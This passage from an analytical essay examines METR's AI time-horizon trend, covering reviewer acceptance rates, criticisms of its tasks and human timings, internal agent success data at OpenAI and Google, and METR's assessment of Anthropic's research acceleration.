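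Some of these rejections may be easy to prevent. A model that breaks a naming convention might follow it if the instructions stated it, whereas a badly designed solution may need rewriting. Maintainers also reject some human-written changes. If they would accept 80% of comparable human work and 50% of the AI's, the AI's work would be accepted about 63% as often as a person's (0.5/0.8).

Rejections can shorten a time horizon by more than one might expect. If reviewers accept a share a of the work that passes automatic tests, whatever the task's length, then the usable horizon, meaning the task length at which half of all attempts produce acceptable work, is

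usable horizon = h × (2a − 1)^(1/b)

Here h is the automatically scored horizon, and b is about 0.87 on METR's suite. If reviewers accept 75% of passing work, the usable horizon is 45% of h, so a 12-hour horizon becomes about five and a half hours. If they accept only half, the formula gives a usable horizon of zero, because even on the shortest tasks, where the model passes every test, no more than half of its work is usable.

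The harm from bad work also depends on how easily someone can spot it. If a program can check the result, a user can let an agent try several times and keep the first success, but if only a person can check it, every failure takes up somebody's time. Kwa argues that some tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating. If METR's curve is extended that far, a 12-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to one of about 8 minutes at 98%. This is only an illustration, because the suite can't measure such high reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

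### The judgment tasks of November 2026

METR included tasks that call for judgment in its update of 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues tested publicly available models on capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and they state in their title that these capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The 3.6-month doubling time is the evidence for rapid improvement, but much of the judgment research requires is hard to measure as a time horizon.

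Newsroom America, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the judgment tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if a model can clear METR's bar without producing an evaluation that METR's researchers would use. In that case, models have improved at the task but still can't replace a researcher at it.

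The change in ratings is evidence that progress on judgment has not stopped. It doesn't give a rate, because the labels are ordered but the distances between them are unknown. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" might take one doubling of a time horizon or five. Counting useful designs wouldn't help much while the count remains at zero. If a model produced 20 designs and none was useful, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, so one success in the next 20 would not be a sign of progress. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

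If the philosophy task showed that models can judge arguments as well as people do, models might also be able to replace human graders, which would make a large suite of open-ended tasks affordable. Relying on AI graders looks unsafe for now, because the AI judge tried on the Remote Labor Index was far more lenient than people.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work. He seems right about that, since the two tasks were chosen for their relevance to AI research. They show that coding results overstate how well models do at some other parts of a researcher's job, but they provide very little evidence about judgment in medicine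 or management.

### Witkin's case against the graph

Witkin's conclusion is much harsher than Kapoor's. He argues that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, and that it is hard to say what substantive thing it does show. He objects to the tasks, to possible leaks of their solutions, and to the people whose working times set the scale. Most of these objections apply more strongly to the level of the trend than to its slope.

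#### Contrived tasks

METR largely agrees with Witkin that its tasks are unrealistic, and describes them as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work. This supports Witkin's complaint about people who use the chart to predict mass replacement of workers. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An agent might need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so that a person needs longer to fix each failure.

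The objection would apply to the slope if models were improving more slowly on realistic tasks than on contrived ones. The 30% figure can't show this, because it is an upper limit on the success rate of one set of models, all released by March 2025. Witkin notes that METR's horizons at 80% success have grown at a similar rate to those at 50%. That is only weak evidence that the slope is right, since METR derives both from the same two-parameter curve and Kwa says they aren't fully independent.

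#### Leaked solutions

About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection behind most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. To estimate how many of these tasks METR used in its 2025 suite, Witkin matched 35 of the suite's 46 HCAST task families to METR's own ratings of contamination risk. Eleven families had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Together, these are 60% of the families he could match, but not necessarily 60% of the tasks, because families differ in size.

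Leaks like these distort the slope only if newer models benefit more from them than older ones did. When METR left out its public tasks, most horizons changed little, but Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by about three-quarters of a doubling. If a trend shows six doublings in two years and the last model's horizon is overstated by that amount, the average doubling time between the first and last models is 4.6 months instead of 4. The drop may not be due to leaks, though, and leaving out public tasks can't rule out leaks in the rest, since a private task's solution may be available elsewhere.

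#### Few people, from one network

METR recruited the people it timed on its tasks mainly through its employees' professional contacts. According to Transformer, 140 people made about four attempts each, and the 2025 suite averaged roughly three successful attempts per task. Witkin argues that nobody can generalize from so few people to all software engineers, let alone to all humans.

Timing only three people per task makes the estimate for any single task imprecise, but it affects the trend much less because random errors partly cancel out across tasks. If people's times typically differ from one another by a factor of 2.3, the average of three people's times would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6. Across 50 tasks with independent errors, the average error would shrink to about 7%. In its sensitivity analysis, METR likewise found that random noise in the human times had little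 effect. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%.

A bias that all the people timed share doesn't cancel out. People from METR's network may be faster than typical engineers, which would make tasks look short and understate AI's ability relative to an average engineer. But they lack context, so they take longer than an expert who knows the project, and Kwa expects top engineers, such as those at AI companies, to be faster too. The horizon therefore refers to hours of work by METR's kind of contractor, and would differ for an average programmer or for the person who wrote the code.

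#### Pay by the hour

Witkin also objects that METR paid these people $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. METR also offered bonuses for success and speed. Anyone who completed a task got half their hourly rate times the average time that everyone spent on it, and the fastest person got their full hourly rate times that average.

On a task that takes four hours on average, someone paid $75 an hour would get $150 for succeeding and another $300 for being fastest. Taking an extra hour would earn them $75, which would be worth it if it reduced their chance of being fastest by less than 25 percentage points. Someone with no chance of being fastest would still have a reason to work slowly, so the bonuses weaken the incentive that Witkin describes but don't remove it.

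Working slowly would distort the slope only if people did it more at some task lengths than at others. Kwa argues that even this would have little effect, because the tasks range over a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks looked twice as long as they should relative to the shortest, the true range would be 12.3 doublings, and a measured doubling time of 7 months would really be about 7.6 months.

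His argument is convincing for the trend since 2019 but not for the latest part of it. Going from one hour to 16 hours takes only four doublings. If a twofold error built up entirely within that range, the true number would be three, and a measured doubling time of 4 months would really be 5.3 months. METR's longest tasks are also the ones that mostly lack human times. Witkin's criticism of the human times is therefore the one that casts the most doubt on claims of recent acceleration, though he doesn't use it that way.

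### Judging a small sample by hand

Researchers could test whether automatic scoring distorts the slope of METR's trend without rebuilding its task suite, by having people judge a sample of work that has already passed, from models of different ages. The main quantity to measure is a, the share of passing work that reviewers accept.

The table shows how changes in *a* would affect a trend in which the automatically scored horizon doubles every 4 months for two years.

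| Share of passing work that reviewers accept | Doublings of the usable horizon | Doubling time of the usable horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 75% throughout | 6.0 | 4.0 months |
| falls from 90% to 75% | 5.2 | 4.6 months |
| rises from 60% to 90% | 8.3 | 2.9 months |

Usable work can therefore improve faster than the test scores suggest. This would happen if companies had first taught models to pass tests and later taught them to write good code. The share could also fall, because longer tasks give a model more chances to do something that the tests don't cover.

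The sample should include the same tasks for every generation of models. Otherwise, newer models will be judged on harder work, since they pass harder tasks, and their acceptance rate may fall for that reason alone. The sample should also cover several kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates on the company's own tasks from 25% for one kind of coding to 79% for monitoring training runs, so a change in the mix of tasks could easily hide a change in the models' performance.

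Reviewers should see old and new models' work in random order, within the same few weeks, without knowing which model produced it. If they judged each generation of models as it came out, they might become stricter over time and miss real progress. Some of the work should come from people, to show how often reviewers reject competent human work. At least two reviewers should judge each piece independently. Reviewers should also judge some work that failed the automatic tests, because the audits of SWE-bench found tests that rejected correct solutions.

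Acceptance is a crude measure, so reviewers should also record why they reject a piece of work and how long it would take to fix. A formatting problem that takes five minutes to fix and a design that takes a day to rewrite both count as rejections, but the second is much worse for anyone using the model. Timing actual repairs is getting harder. METR noted in its February 2026 progress report that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates measures based on how long a task takes. Reviewers in a study could avoid this by repairing one piece of work at a time.

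Forty passing pieces of work from each generation would be a reasonable start, but reviewing them would detect only large changes. If the acceptance rate rose from 60% to 70%, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points, as large as the change itself. With 180 pieces from each generation, it would be 5 points, just enough to detect a ten-point change. With two reviewers each spending half an hour per piece, this would take 180 hours for each generation and cost about $9,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. That is only slightly more than Lee's estimate for a single human attempt at a 160-hour task.

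## Check against records of use inside AI companies

Paying people to review hundreds of pieces of work is slow, but AI companies already have records of agents attempting real jobs. Their researchers give coding agents work all day because they want it done, so no benchmark developer has picked the tasks for being cheap to score or likely to show progress. The work is also AI research, the kind of work METR's suite fits best, so if METR's trend describes any real work well, it should describe this work.

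These records have a selection effect of their own, because researchers choose which jobs to hand over and may choose differently as models improve.

### What agents completed at OpenAI and Google

In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for tasks that people in its research organization gave to coding agents. These people included managers and infrastructure engineers as well as researchers. An AI classifier judged whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a human. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

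Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once, which is help that METR's agents don't get. In its November update, OpenAI gave estimated success rates for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

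Agents' success rates varied widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 72% of technical questions but only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. For broader categories, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives success rates between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

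Leaving out uncertain outcomes, as OpenAI did in September, partly brings back a bias that records of real use might have avoided. Suppose agents clearly complete 40 tasks out of 100 and clearly fail at 40, and the classifier labels the other 20 uncertain. The reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If the uncertain cases are mostly work that takes judgment to assess, and agents are worse at such work, the reported rate is too high.

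Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it shows a level but not a rate of progress. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work are becoming automated.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from Google and OpenAI to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon at around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and errors in the tools that agents use.

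For the benchmark side of the comparison, he converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons, at about five points per doubling. The results are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Multiplying back gives the horizons he is comparing them with:

OpenAI: 16 minutes × 33 = 528 minutes, or 8.8 hours

Google: 9 minutes × 41 = 369 minutes, or 6.2 hours

Both exceed the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces, which is four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Measured against four hours, the gaps are 15-fold and 27-fold, so the conversion enlarges the gap but doesn't create it. The smaller figures may also be too low, because stronger models have come out since Mythos Preview in early 2026.

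#### Whose working time counts

On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's length estimates refer to a researcher who knows the code, a task that takes that person 16 minutes would take a contractor between 80 minutes and 4.8 hours. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to between 1.8- and 6.6-fold. The same correction would reduce Google's gap from 41-fold to between 2.3- and 8.2-fold.

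Naam anticipates this reply. He accepts that an expert might work up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, but points out that his gaps are larger than that. A tenfold correction would still leave gaps of about 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold. It is unclear how much of the correction applies, because OpenAI describes task length only as the estimated time "a human" would take and doesn't say how well that human knows the project.

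#### Requests that nobody could complete

A researcher's request, unlike one of METR's tasks, may be vague or may turn out to be impossible. If a share u of requests fails for such reasons, an agent has to succeed on more than 80% of the others to reach 80% overall:

success needed on the other requests = 0.8 / (1 − u)

When u is 10%, the agent needs an 88.9% success rate on sound requests, which it can reach only on shorter tasks. The table gives the resulting horizon as a percentage of what it would be if every request were sound, using the steepness of METR's usual success curve (β = 0.6).

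| Requests that nobody could complete | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 45% | 77% |
| 15% | 20% | 66% |
| 20% | no horizon | 55% |

If 15% of requests are faulty, the 80% horizon is five times too short as a measure of the model's ability. If 20% are faulty, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time, so a real one has no 80% horizon. Naam adjusts for this, but his result depends heavily on getting the faulty share right. He says that uncertainty about the share doesn't change his overall conclusions much. That is believable for the level, since a 33-fold gap would still be more than 16-fold after a twofold error. It is less reassuring once the difference in working time is included, because that difference and an error in the share could together account for most of the gap.

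Faulty requests are also part of the job, so someone deciding how much work to give an agent should count them, along with failures that a colleague would have avoided by asking a question. Naam's low figures may therefore fairly describe what happens at these companies, even if they understate what the models can do with clear instructions.

### Whether the gap is widening

A constant gap would delay METR's trend without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues relied on this in 2025 when they argued that their long-range forecast would hold despite a tenfold error in the absolute measurements. A 33-fold gap would be a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

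But Naam says the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. The four percentages in OpenAI's November update allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two length groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Drawing METR's kind of success curve through both points for March, and again for October, gives these horizons:

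| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The two rows come from the same data, but one shows fairly fast progress and the other almost none. This is because agents improved more on longer tasks between March and October, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. Each doubling of task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69 in March but only 0.46 in October. On a flatter curve, task length has to fall much further to raise success from 50% to 80%.

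The 80% row is less reliable because it extends the curve from tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of about 15 minutes. Its October figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's partly by chance, because Naam raised OpenAI's success rates before calculating his. But the calculation supports his observation that the 80% horizon has grown slowly, and suggests that the slow growth depends on the choice of 80%. Faulty requests and broken tools could produce the same pattern by capping the success rate on short tasks. The 80% horizon would then stall as models approached the cap, while the 50% horizon kept growing.

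At 3.6 months per doubling, METR's trend would have risen by 1.9 doublings between March and October. The gap would therefore have widened by about half at 50% success and threefold at 80%.

A third way to read the percentages requires no extrapolation. In seven months, the log-odds of success rose by 1.05 on tasks of two to four hours and by 1.28 on tasks of four to eight hours, or 1.8 and 2.2 a year. On METR's suite, a 3.6-month doubling time corresponds to about 2.0 a year. So agents at OpenAI improved on tasks of a few hours about as fast as METR's trend implies. This supports using METR's slope as a guide to AI research, provided that the tasks in each group were about equally hard in March and October.

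### How delegation can hide progress or imitate it

They may not have been. Researchers who see agents handling routine jobs may start giving them harder ones that would take a person just as long. Suppose all the tasks in a group take people three hours, and an agent's success depends on whether they are routine or hard:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine tasks | 60% | 80% |
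| Success on hard tasks | 20% | 40% |
| Share of tasks that are routine | 80% | 30% |
| Measured success | 52% | 52% |

The agent has improved by 20 points on both kinds of task, but the measured success rate hasn't moved because researchers now delegate mostly hard tasks. If the same happened at every task length, the horizon would stay flat too. This is composition drift caused by the people who use the agents.

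Drift in the tasks people assign can also exaggerate progress, if people learn what agents are good at and stop asking for other work. OpenAI published success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for inference (running finished models). If monitoring rose from one-fifth to three-fifths of these tasks, and inference code made up the rest, average success would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents stayed the same.

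OpenAI itself said that part of the rise in success may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In its September data, OpenAI found that staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower success. But use also grew notably in technical help and monitoring, where agents do best, which would tend to raise it.

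A change in the mix of tasks probably can't explain the whole rise. Even if success rates in the two groups of tasks differed as much as those for monitoring and inference code, 43% of all tasks would have had to shift from the harder group to the easier one to raise the overall success rate by 23 percentage points. That is a large shift for seven months, though success rates could vary more within a category than between categories.

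To settle the matter, a company could save a few hundred real requests from each period, along with a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and give all of them to both old and new models. In the example above, the results would be:

| | March's requests | October's requests |
|---|---|---|
| March's model | 52% | 32% |
| October's model | 72% | 52% |

Usage records contain only the top-left and bottom-right cells, where each model handles requests from its own period, and these are equal. Running both models on the same requests shows the 20-point improvement, and running one model on both sets shows that the requests became harder. The saved requests should come from both periods, because the March set contains only what researchers thought worth trying at the time. The company would also have to keep the finished solutions out of newer models' training data.

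An easier check would use records OpenAI already has. OpenAI sorts agent use into categories with Epoch AI's taxonomy of AI research, so it could calculate the success rate in each category and average the rates, always weighting each category by its share of use in March. This would remove the effect of use shifting from coding to monitoring, but not the effect of requests getting harder within either category.

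Even accurate success rates wouldn't show how useful agents are. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said in an internal poll that they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. They may value an agent that fails half the time if failures are quick to spot and retrying takes little effort.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

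From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes the report, which METR published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It was highly uncertain about this estimate and said the true multiple could be 1.3 or 3.

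The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data include three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. An earlier estimate, made without the newest models, was 1.7 times.

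METR worked with internal data, but the acceleration of 1.9 comes from benchmark scores, not from jobs that staff gave to agents. METR warns that the index measures easily verified tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement. If the index had always overstated progress by the same factor, that factor would cancel out when METR divided the new rate by the old one. But 1.9 would be too high if progress has sped up more on verifiable work than on other work. Suppose each kind makes up half of the work we want to measure, and both used to improve by 10 points a year. If verifiable work now improves by 19 points a year and the rest still improves by 10, the average is 14.5 points, an acceleration of 1.45 instead of 1.9.

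Progress may have accelerated unevenly even across tasks whose results can be checked. In a podcast episode on the report, the careers organization 80,000 Hours notes that mathematics scores haven't been improving much faster than before, even though AI is now solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Benchmark scores can evidently fail to reflect important gains, as well as exaggerate them.

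#### A faster trend or a single jump

Toby Ord estimates a smaller acceleration than METR does from the same index, about 1.4, because he allows for a one-off jump in ability with Mythos. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a jump of this kind. If the old rate were 10 points a year, the two estimates would differ by 5 points for the past year. METR's fit includes those points in a faster trend, while Ord considers them a step that won't recur every year.

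METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, different benchmarks and certain models left out, and nearly every version still gave a figure of around two. But none of these checks could cover work that every benchmark leaves out. METR also acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when one compares its models with those of other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. Since August 2025, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen at about 1.2 times the rate that Epoch estimates for the best models since late 2024. If the frontier as a whole had sped up 1.9-fold, a horizon that used to double every 4 months would now double about every 2.1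 months, but METR's November figure is 3.6 months. That comparison is loose, because METR's fit may cover a longer period and leaves out models it hasn't tested, but it is a reason not to apply Anthropic's 1.9-fold speedup to METR's chart.

Employees' own estimates would give a much larger figure. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do. If AI made people 12 times faster at half of their work and no faster at the other half, they would finish it all in 1/24 + 1/2 of the original time, a speed-up of only about 1.8 times.

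#### What outsiders can check

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's account as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose how much they depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

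In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

The redactions affect the debate with Ord. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the index scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. Outsiders can't weigh that evidence, but they can test the index result against public scores. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did this expecting to cast doubt on METR's finding, but ended up convinced. His check makes an error in the index data less likely.
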